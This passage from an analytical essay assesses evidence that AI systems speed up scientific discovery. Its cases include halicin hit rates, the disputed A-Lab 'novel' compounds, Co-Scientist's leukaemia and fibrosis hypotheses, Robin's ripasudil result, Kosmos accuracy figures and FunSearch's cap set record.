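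The system also chose its experiments more crudely than the 2004 rule did. It picked the hypotheses with the largest weights in its statistical model, without calculating which test would be most informative for its price. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that running the system at a larger scale would require better selection.

People prepared the chemical stocks, moved some plates between machines, carried data between computers that were not networked, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. They had also fixed the general form of the question, which was whether adding a nutrient changes resistance to a stress. When the researchers tried hypotheses combining several conditions, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect. King says in the announcement that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the broader significance of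 results.

### Hit rates and the discovery of halicin

Drug researchers often judge a selection method by its hit rate, the share of tested candidates that pass a threshold set beforehand. A hit rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate that untargeted testing would have produced. *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example of machine selection, the antibiotic candidate halicin.

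Researchers first tested 2,335 molecules in the laboratory, and 120 of them reduced the growth of the bacterium *E. coli* by at least 80%, a hit rate of 5.1%. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to rank about 6,100 molecules from a library of drugs and drug candidates. They then tested the 99 highest-ranked molecules, and 51 inhibited growth, a hit rate of 51.5%.

The tenfold gain depends partly on which molecules were available. The training collection was mostly approved drugs and natural products, and a different library could have a different proportion of active molecules. But the researchers also tested 63 of the lowest-ranked molecules from the second library and found only two hits, or 3.2%. The network was therefore separating active from inactive molecules within one library, though a random sample from that library would have been a better baseline than the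 molecules it ranked last.

Most of the 51 hits were of little interest as new antibiotics. The researchers narrowed them down by how far each had progressed in clinical research, how toxic it was likely to be and how little it resembled the molecules in the training set. They chose halicin, which other scientists had studied as a possible diabetes drug. Halicin killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and cleared infections in mice.

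The team then ranked more than 107 million molecules from a much larger database and tested 23 of the most promising. Eight (35%) were active. The software could examine far more candidates than any laboratory could, but a person still had to obtain and test each sample.

### How much faster, and how much better

A hit rate is a suitable measure when researchers need many good candidates. When they need one result above a certain level, they use the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach that level divided by the number the AI-guided method needs. The enhancement factor measures how much better the AI-guided method's best result is than the reference method's after the same number of experiments. The simple version used here is the ratio of the two results.

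Suppose a chemist wants a high yield from a reaction and tries both guided and random search:

| Experiments so far | Best yield, guided | Best yield, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 80% | 60% |
| 40 | 84% | 70% |
| 100 | 85% | 80% |

For a target yield of 80%, guided search needs 20 experiments and random search needs 100, so the acceleration factor is 5. For a target of 60%, guided search needs 10 and random search needs 20, so the factor is 2. The enhancement factor is 80/60, or 1.33, after 20 experiments and 1.06 after 100. An acceleration factor therefore means little without its target, and anyone who picks the target after seeing the results can pick one that gives a larger factor.

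Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, calculated such factors for catalysts that help split water. They used four collections of 2,121 metal oxides each. Laboratories had already measured every material, so software could "choose" experiments one at a time by looking up the results, and the researchers could replay the search with many different rules.

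Guided search was up to 20 times as fast as random selection in the best cases, but in others it was substantially slower because the rule did not suit the goal. The three goals were finding one good catalyst, finding all the good catalysts, and building a model that predicts the performance of every material. A rule that keeps testing materials close to the current best may find a good catalyst quickly, but it collects little data on other materials, so it is a poor way to build a general model.

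In *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed published comparisons and found a median acceleration factor of 6. Acceleration factors tended to rise with the number of variables, as one would expect from the weakness of the reference method. If good results occupy a tenth of the range of each variable, random search needs about 10 tries on average with one variable, but about 1,000 with three. Enhancement factors varied more than a hundredfold and were highest after roughly 10 to 20 experiments per variable.

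A reasonable first guess is that a self-driving laboratory will need one-sixth as many experiments as a random search in a defined space. This probably overstates the gain over current practice, because chemists do not choose experiments at random and a team whose guided search did badly has less reason to publish the comparison. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes a more demanding test for a system in which a language model helps choose the experiments, for example to develop a process for making antibodies. Hur and Lee plan to compare the system with human-guided design, random search, a regular grid and ordinary Bayesian optimisation under the same budget, but have not yet reported results.

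### The A-Lab and the 41 "novel" compounds

The best-known dispute over a self-driving laboratory concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

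The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, and the team cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's system, GNoME, uses neural networks to predict which arrangements of atoms are stable. A slower physics calculation checks the promising ones and supplies more training data. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million candidate crystals and a hit rate above 80%. A hit meant that the physics calculation agreed with the network, so most of the crystals existed only as predictions. They counted 736 that experimenters had made independently. The A-Lab seemed to offer a way to make many more.

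For each target, one machine-learning model suggested up to five recipes by analogy with published ones, and another proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them and ground the product into a powder. They then measured the powder's X-ray diffraction pattern, a set of peaks characteristic of how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Software used the pattern to identify the compounds and estimate how much of each was present.

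If less than half of the product was the target compound, active-learning software chose the next synthesis route. It recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted and avoided routes that led to compounds too stable to react further. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, it found a route through a more reactive intermediate, which increased the yield by about 70%.

The initial recipes, modelled on the literature, produced 35 of the 41 compounds. Active learning added six and improved the yield of three others. Only 37% of the 355 recipes produced their target. The team did not run a second search with random or human-chosen recipes, so the 71% success rate is not evidence of acceleration in the sense defined above.

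Soon after publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London publicly questioned the identification of the products. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University joined in a full re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection concerns disorder. Each kind of atom has its own positions in an ordered crystal, but in a disordered one, two kinds, such as magnesium and nickel, share positions at random. Disorder is common in real materials but difficult to include in calculations, and the Materials Project contains no crystals with this kind of disorder. An ordered version of a well-known disordered compound can therefore appear in the database as a material that nobody has made.

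The critics concluded that the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ was a random mixture of a kind chemists had studied for years, rather than the predicted ordered crystal. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's measurement had no such peak. The length of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the magnesium value to the nickel value, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms to every nickel atom.

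Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 products that the original team had classed as clear successes, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

- In 24 cases, there was no evidence for the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version.
- In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the measured pattern very poorly.
- In eight cases, the team had compared the measurement with a different structure from the one originally predicted.
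- In three cases, the identification was correct but the compound was already in the standard database of known crystals.

Five of the "novel" compounds were lead and antimony oxides that chemists had reported in disordered form in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar problems in the small part of the GNoME database they looked at. They did not estimate how many of its 2.2 million predictions are affected.

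For their re-analysis, Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim that their alternative fits are definitive. In some of the lead compounds, the atoms scatter X-rays so similarly that diffraction could hardly detect an ordered arrangement. In those cases, the critics rely on the principle that a known material is a better explanation than a new one when both fit the data. That is a sound reason to reject a claim of discovery, but it does not prove that the ordered compound was absent.

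Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he provided further data to support the original identifications. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots and the recipe planning, which the critics also praised, but not of the claim of novelty, which depended on the autonomous analysis.

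About two years after the original paper, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". After re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand, the team stood by 36 of 40 reported successes and classed four as inconclusive. They removed another compound that was not new even to the platform, because it had been in the training data by mistake.

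The original paper did say that the targets were new to the laboratory's software, but the same sentence added that, as far as the team knew, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. Readers could therefore reasonably read "novel" in the ordinary sense. The team has since corrected the paper and no longer claims 41 new materials, but it and its critics still disagree about how many samples the software identified correctly. On the corrected count, the A-Lab made 36 of the remaining 57 targets, or 63%, which would be a respectable result for automated synthesis if the identifications are correct.

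The dispute also shows why a self-driving laboratory needs a reliable evaluator. The A-Lab's software counted a recipe as successful if it found the target compound in the pattern, and the critics argue that it should also have tested whether known materials explained the pattern. The software used the same result to determine whether to stop or try another recipe, so an error would have misdirected the search as well as making the final count wrong. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person would have to analyse such data until AI systems could handle disorder.

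### Cheaper proteins from a language model's recipes

A more recent project optimised something easy to measure, so it did not have to identify an unknown product. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with molecular machinery extracted from cells, so nobody has to keep the cells alive. It is fast, but the ingredients are expensive.

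The language model GPT-5 designed batches of reaction mixtures. Other software checked that each design was complete and physically possible, and Ginkgo's robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein they produced. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture reduced the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the previous best published method, and increased the amount of protein per litre by 27%.

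The saving came from both a cheaper mixture and a higher output. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein that litre makes. If the cost per gram falls to 0.60 of its old value and the output rises to 1.27 times its old value, the mixture costs 0.60 × 1.27, or about 0.76, times as much as before. The model therefore found a mixture that was about 24% cheaper per litre.

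The saving is useful, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-5 chose experiments, because the comparison was with an earlier published recipe whose developers had not tested the same 36,000 mixtures. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, or even a random search over sensible ingredients, might have found much of the same improvement with so many attempts. The main results also concern only one protein, a fluorescent protein that researchers often use because its glow is easy to measure. Other proteins may need different mixtures.

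A simple test of whether a language model learns from its experiments is to shuffle the results, so that each is attached to the wrong experiment, and see whether the model's choices change. Hur and Lee describe work by Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that language-model systems for designing experiments often made the same choices with shuffled results as with real ones. Those systems were relying on prior knowledge of the subject, which can still produce good experiments, but later rounds then add little beyond more attempts. The finding concerns older systems, so the test is worth repeating on current models in a real laboratory.

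### What robots still need from people

Robots also fail in ordinary physical ways. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes racks jamming, samples spilling and ingredients running out overnight at the A-Lab. The robots cannot always restart themselves, so the system alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

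Some failures result from limits on what the robots can do to a sample. Slow reactions affected 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab originally failed to make. The standard remedy is to grind the powder again and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the active-learning software could not call for those steps. When people carried them out by hand, two more targets formed, including the disputed Mg₃NiO₄.

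Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. This measures throughput, unlike an acceleration factor, which is based on how many experiments a search needs. In principle the two gains multiply, so a system that needs a sixth as many experiments and completes each one 100 times as fast would reach its target 600 times as fast if nothing else delayed it. In practice, people still have to check the results. The A-Lab made its disputed samples in 17 days, but the correction took about two years.

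### Who chooses the target

An acceleration factor compares two routes to the same target and does not measure whether the target is useful. People chose the targets in all of these studies, often for convenience. The A-Lab's team selected compounds that were likely to be stable and would not react with air, but did not require them to be useful. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project measured a protein that glows. Stokes and colleagues looked for molecules that stop bacteria growing in a dish, which an antibiotic must do, but a molecule that does this still needs much more work to become a safe medicine.

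Adam's targets were better justified scientifically, since each orphan enzyme was a gap in biologists' understanding of yeast. But biologists had found those gaps before the robot started work. Testing whether software can choose worthwhile targets would require a different experiment, in which software and scientists each pick problems for the same laboratory and independent experts judge the results without knowing who chose each problem.

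## Case reports of language models proposing hypotheses

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Google's Co-Scientist and on Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse. In both systems, language-model agents propose and rank biomedical hypotheses, and people run the experiments. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described the hypotheses as "largely straightforward", since most were that a particular drug would work for a particular disease. The evidence consists mainly of case reports, in which developers describe a few projects in detail, usually without a comparison group.

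### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

A scientist starts by giving Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, such as considering only approved drugs. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which every agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models and had its own instructions.

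A generation agent searches the web for relevant papers, summarises them and drafts hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts and looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.

A reflection agent then criticises the drafts, much as a peer reviewer would. A quick first review discards ideas with obvious flaws. The rest get a full review with a literature search, and a deeper review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately. In a test on ideas that other scientists had already published, the search lowered the agent's novelty rating from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

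Next comes a tournament, in which a ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time and decides which is better. Leading hypotheses meet in a simulated debate of several turns, and weaker ones get a shorter comparison. The results feed into Elo ratings, a method that chess players use to rank themselves. In the standard version, if hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

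E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is A's expected score, and K sets how much a single match can change the rating. In Co-Scientist, every new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. Against an opponent with 1,400, its expected score is 0.24. If K is 32, it gains 24 points for a win and loses 8 for a loss.

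An evolution agent then revises the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps in their reasoning. Each revision enters the tournament alongside the original, so a bad revision cannot displace a good idea. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions for the next cycle.

### What an Elo rating measures

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. But the system assigns these ratings itself, by judging debates between hypotheses. Revised hypotheses could win more debates because they are more likely to be true or because they are more persuasive.

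The researchers tried to answer this objection with outside judges. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, four other language models rated Co-Scientist's output above that of rival models. On 11 of these goals, human experts ranked the outputs of four systems without knowing which was which, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. The average across all four systems is 2.5, so this lead is narrow, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

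The system was also weak at judging correctness. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, its reflection agent scored 0.65 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google has since released much stronger models, which probably judge better. Even so, a tournament among hypotheses cannot replace an experiment, and its errors can mislead the search, as weight sharing misled architecture search.

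### Leukaemia drugs

The paper follows Co-Scientist's hypotheses into the laboratory on three subjects:

| Test | Put forward | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, single drugs | 30 top-ranked candidates | 5, chosen by oncologists | 3 active |
| Leukaemia, drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3, chosen by experts | 1 active |
| Leukaemia, drug combinations | 7 combinations | 7 | Mostly synergistic in one cell line, mixed in another |
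| Liver fibrosis, drug targets | A ranked list | 3, chosen by experts | 2 active |
| Gene transfer in bacteria | A ranked list | The top hypothesis | Matched an unpublished finding |

For the first test, the system looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers tested the five drugs the oncologists chose on leukaemia cells in dishes. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which halved the cells' viability at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. It affected a line of non-leukaemic cells only at far higher concentrations.

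Binimetinib also shows how little such a result can mean for patients. In an earlier mid-stage clinical trial, it had limited effect in people with leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues reply that those patients had relapsed after many treatments, while Co-Scientist proposed the drug for newly diagnosed patients. The drug might work for them, but cell experiments cannot establish whether it does. A later analysis by Co-Scientist instead recommended binimetinib for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group similar to the one in the disappointing trial.

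For the second set, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Of the three that the experts picked, only KIRA6 was clearly active. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that one leukaemia line, KG-1a, was 18 times as sensitive to it as the non-leukaemic control. The other lines are less encouraging:

| Cell line | Type | Concentration that halves viability |
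|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemic control | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM |

Two of the four leukaemia lines needed five to ten times as much KIRA6 as the control did. A dose high enough to kill those cells in a patient would probably harm healthy cells first. The researchers interpret the result to mean that KIRA6 may still be useful against leukaemias that resemble KG-1a. The protein it blocks had already been studied in this disease, and Co-Scientist itself rated the idea only moderately novel.

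The hit rates of three in five and one in three are hard to interpret because the oncologists helped select the drugs. They know which drugs are likely to kill leukaemia cells, and might have found three active ones in a list of 30 from another source. To separate the system's contribution from the oncologists', the researchers could also test some drugs that Co-Scientist ranked low, as the halicin study did, and some that oncologists chose without it.

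Google's defence is that it designed the system for use with experts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on both papers, likewise presents Co-Scientist and Robin as assistants that always work with a scientist. On that view, the system should be judged by how much of the experts' time it takes. An expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the leukaemia goal, and the final review took about three hours. These short times are good evidence that the tool is convenient, but they don't show how much of the success was due to the tool and how much to the oncologists.

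### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study did include a human comparison, though a very small one. Liver fibrosis is scarring that follows long-term damage, and few drugs treat it. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist which regulators of gene activity might drive fibrosis. They tested the answers on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. A signalling protein made the organoids scar, and cells that produced collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under the microscope.

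Co-Scientist suggested targeting the enzymes HDAC and DNMT1 and the protein BRD4. The HDAC inhibitor and all three BRD4 inhibitors blocked scarring without harming the cells. The DNMT1 inhibitor did not, and it was toxic. Gary Peltz, a co-author of the study, chose two other targets after reading the literature, but inhibitors of those had no effect.

Two of the AI's three targets worked in the organoids and neither of Peltz's two did, which favours the AI but is weak evidence. If it made no difference who chose the targets, both successes would still be among the AI's three 30% of the time. The organoids may also have missed a real effect. Peltz had chosen one target, EZH2, because blocking it had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment. Only clinical evidence can settle whether the mice or the organoids better predict what happens in human patients.

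The HDAC inhibitor, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer drug, so its safety record in people would make a clinical trial easier to start. Most drug repurposing has this advantage, which is one reason developers of such systems favour it. Another reason is that the list of existing drugs is finite, so the search space is known in advance, as in architecture search.

### Gene transfer in bacteria

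The third test used a question whose answer the researchers already knew. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands are stretches of DNA that move between bacteria in protein shells, as viruses do, and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A group at Imperial College London had found that the same islands reach many different species by attaching their shells to tails from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria the resulting particle can enter.

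*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group put the question to Co-Scientist before publishing or otherwise revealing this result. After running for two days, the system ranked highest the hypothesis that the islands interact with the tails of diverse viruses.

The system may have been able to infer the answer from earlier papers, though it could not have copied it from one. It could search the literature on these islands and on viral tails, and the people who framed the question already knew the answer. Their question, which asked how one particular kind of element spreads among species, also ruled out most of biology. A defender could reply that most hypotheses are inferences from earlier work, as Swanson's idea about fish oil was, and that the system still had to rank this explanation above its others.

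Both points are reasonable, and together they make the match evidence that the model inferred well from the literature on a well-posed question. A single match does not show how reliably it can do this. A better test would use many unpublished results, count how often the top hypothesis was right, and put the same questions to specialists who did not know the answers.

Google has since connected Co-Scientist more closely to laboratory work. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) linked it to a partly automated reactor and had it design a safer way of making MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. The reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the intended one. This claim is cautiously worded, which is appropriate after the dispute over the A-Lab's compounds.

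### How Robin found ripasudil

Robin covers more of the research cycle than the 2025 version of Co-Scientist did, because it also analyses the experimental data and uses the results to propose the next experiments. In the preprint *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness with few treatments.

The researchers gave Robin the name of the disease. Its literature agents reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease, each with a laboratory test, or assay, for studying drugs. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensing cells. The light-sensing cells constantly shed worn-out material, which the epithelium engulfs and digests in a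 process called phagocytosis. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

It then read about 400 more papers and ranked 30 candidate treatments. The researchers tested the top five on a standard line of retinal cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells material from light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads instead because they were available. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, found that the compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Y-27632 blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

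Robin next recommended RNA sequencing, which shows how active each gene is, to learn how the compound affects the cells. The gene *ABCA1*, which encodes a pump that removes fats from cells, was three times as active in treated cells. This could point to a new drug target, or it could result from any large increase in phagocytosis. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that they need further experiments to determine which explanation is right, such as repeating the measurement with an unrelated drug that also increases phagocytosis.

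In a second round, the team tested ten more of Robin's suggestions, and the best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human scientist who analyzed the same experiment calculated a 1.75-fold increase. The preprint describes the two methods as similar except for a background correction that made little difference, so it is unclear why the results differ. The comparison with Y-27632 is also uneven, because the team used ripasudil at five times the concentration.

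Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement, describe the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven. People did more than that suggests:

- They chose the disease, and decided how many of the ranked candidates to test.
- They substituted the beads, wrote the detailed protocols and carried out the experiments.
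- They told Finch what kind of analysis to do, using instructions that experts had refined.
- They processed the raw RNA sequences before Finch analysed them.
- They wrote the paper.

Experts also shaped the ranking by comparing pairs of Robin's hypotheses, and the researchers used their choices to write the judging model's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. Robin's tournament therefore matches expert opinion better than an uninstructed judge would, but agreement with experts doesn't make a hypothesis correct. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study of AI scientist systems, gives Robin full credit only for generating hypotheses.

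### Was ripasudil an obvious choice?

Some scientists responded that the idea was obvious in retrospect, and the preprint partly supports them. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 can restore phagocytosis in retinal cells. Scientists had also proposed ROCK inhibitors for the "wet" form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina. A specialist who has decided to increase phagocytosis could easily think of trying a ROCK inhibitor that is already used as an eye drug.

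In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania, who thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, and that its researchers would have struggled to find the idea without the agents. Andrew White, one of FutureHouse's founders, added that patients would not care how obvious the idea was if the drug helped them.

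White's argument is medically sound, because if ripasudil works, an easy idea that nobody had pursued is as valuable as a brilliant one. The argument is less useful for judging the system, because finding neglected combinations of known facts is a different ability from seeing what specialists cannot. FutureHouse accepts this distinction, and told Tran that the discovery was not yet a "move 37", a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. FutureHouse could have settled the argument by asking several specialists for their best candidates before announcing Robin's.

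In its May 2026 update, FutureHouse reported further tests in retinal cells from human donors and a less obvious candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that alters the cell's daily clock. Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to treat the disease that way. KL001 is better evidence of originality than ripasudil, but it is further from use because nobody has yet given it to people.

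### Kosmos and the accuracy of its conclusions

White and Sam Rodriques, who supervised the work on Robin, also led the work on a larger system, Kosmos, at the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad question, and it runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks to analyse the data or search the literature, then adds the results to a shared record that it uses to plan the next cycle. It does no laboratory work. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

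This study is unusual in measuring how often the system was right. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for them. They found that 79.4% were accurate, with large differences by type. The counts below are the only whole numbers consistent with the published percentages:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
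| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The synthesis statements matter most here because they contain Kosmos's interpretations of its findings, including any new hypothesis. Eight of the 19 were wrong. With so few statements, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports as representative. Even so, a scientist should expect to check every interpretation before acting on it.

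The researchers also present seven discoveries. Three reproduce results that other scientists had already reached, two add support to existing discoveries, one is a new analytical method, and one is a finding about ageing neurons that the researchers describe as previously unknown.

In one of the reproductions, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry from mice whose body temperature had fallen, a state that protects the brain from injury. Like the original researchers, it concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out the alternative that the cells were making new ones, by looking for correlations between nucleotides and their raw materials. But the data included only the amount of each chemical, not how fast the cells were making it, so the absence of a correlation could not rule out new synthesis, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge.

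This is a general risk for systems that test their own ideas. A test supports a hypothesis only if the result could have counted against it, and a dataset collected for another purpose may not allow such a result. A test's expected information gain is zero bits if each possible result is equally likely under both explanations. A language model can still write a convincing account of such a test, and a reader who sees only the conclusion may not notice that the test was uninformative.

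The claim that Kosmos does months of work in a day also rests on rough estimates. The researchers assumed that a person would need 15 minutes for each paper Kosmos read and two hours for each data analysis, which gives about 4.1 months per run. Scientists who supplied the problems estimated 6.1 months on average. The first figure counts everything Kosmos did, including dead ends, and an expert might reach the same finding after reading 50 papers instead of 1,500. The second is a more direct estimate of how long scientists would take to reach the same findings, but it averages seven estimates by the system's collaborators.

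### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

In the Virtual Lab, language models designed a method instead of proposing a hypothesis directly. One agent played the principal investigator and set the agenda, others acted as specialists in fields such as immunology, and a critic looked for errors. They were asked to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. People supervised the work at a high level.

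The agents chose to mutate four known nanobodies. They assembled a sequence of specialised programs to score the mutations, predict how each nanobody would attach to the virus and refine the estimates. This produced 92 designs. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the work, highlights two that gained binding in laboratory tests, one to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1.

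Two in 92 is about 2%, which may be a good rate for a difficult target. Judging what the agents contributed would require comparing that rate with those for random mutations of the same four nanobodies and for a human specialist using the same programs. Much of the scoring came from protein models that scientists had developed earlier, so the agents mainly contributed by choosing the tools and combining them sensibly.

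### Possible, but how often?

One sound case report is enough to establish that something is possible. The Robin report shows that language-model agents, given the name of a disease, can identify a drug that changes the relevant cells, while people do the laboratory work. Estimating how often such projects succeed requires knowing the number of attempts, and these reports include little information about failed ones.

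Gottweis and colleagues used 203 research goals to study Elo ratings but describe laboratory results for only three topics. The Robin preprint also lists hypotheses that the system generated for ten other diseases, but gives no experimental results for them. The untested ideas may be as good as the tested ones, but they cannot count as successes or failures.

The number of attempts can be uncertain even within a single project. The Robin preprint describes five treatments in the first round and ten in the second, while FutureHouse's announcement gives ten for the first. The preprint's list of drug concentrations covers 20 treatments, which fits the announcement better. Ripasudil was the best of either 15 or 20 treatments, depending on which account is right. In the Co-Scientist work, only four of the eight single drugs were active. Gottweis and colleagues report the inactive drugs in the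 text, but they write in a figure caption that experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses.

Incomplete records are common in the field. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems, mostly for computing research, and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method of checking whether a result was new. The survey also warns that a system's claim may be the best of many attempts, chosen after the results were in, which a reader cannot check without the logs.

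Unreported failures can change what a forecaster should conclude from a published success. Suppose 20 laboratories try a system and each has a 10% chance of a publishable success. The chance of at least one success is 88%. If 200 laboratories try a system with a 1% chance each, the chance is 87%. At least one success is almost equally likely in both cases, even though the first system is ten times as likely to succeed in each laboratory.

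The same problem affects trends. If laboratories make 50 attempts one year and 10% succeed, they can publish five discoveries. If they make 400 attempts the next year and 5% succeed, they can publish 20. The number of published discoveries would quadruple while the success rate halved. The extra discoveries would be real and could benefit science, but they would come from wider use, not better hypotheses. Companies may also keep their best results secret, which would make the published count too low.

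## Results where checking is cheap: mathematics, algorithms and cryptography

Mathematics, algorithm design and parts of cryptography share the main advantage of NAS, a fast and reliable evaluator, though the search is for a proof, a program or an attack on a code. AI has produced its most impressive scientific results in these fields, most of them in 2026.

### Programs that search for better programs

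FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) evolve computer programs. People write a simple first program and a scorer, which runs each program and rates its output. In each round, a language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes a variation for the scorer to rate. The search can succeed even if many variations are bad, because the scorer filters them out.

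One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points are in a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. A program can check this set in a fraction of a second. For each of the 130,816 pairs of points, it computes the one point that would complete a line and confirms that this point is not in the set.

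Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. This count includes the failures, which most of the biomedical case reports leave out. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months, so the advantage was covering many problems at once.

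Such a search needs a score that can rise gradually. Incomplete proofs don't get partial credit, so the systems behind the 2026 results relied much more on long chains of reasoning by language models.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

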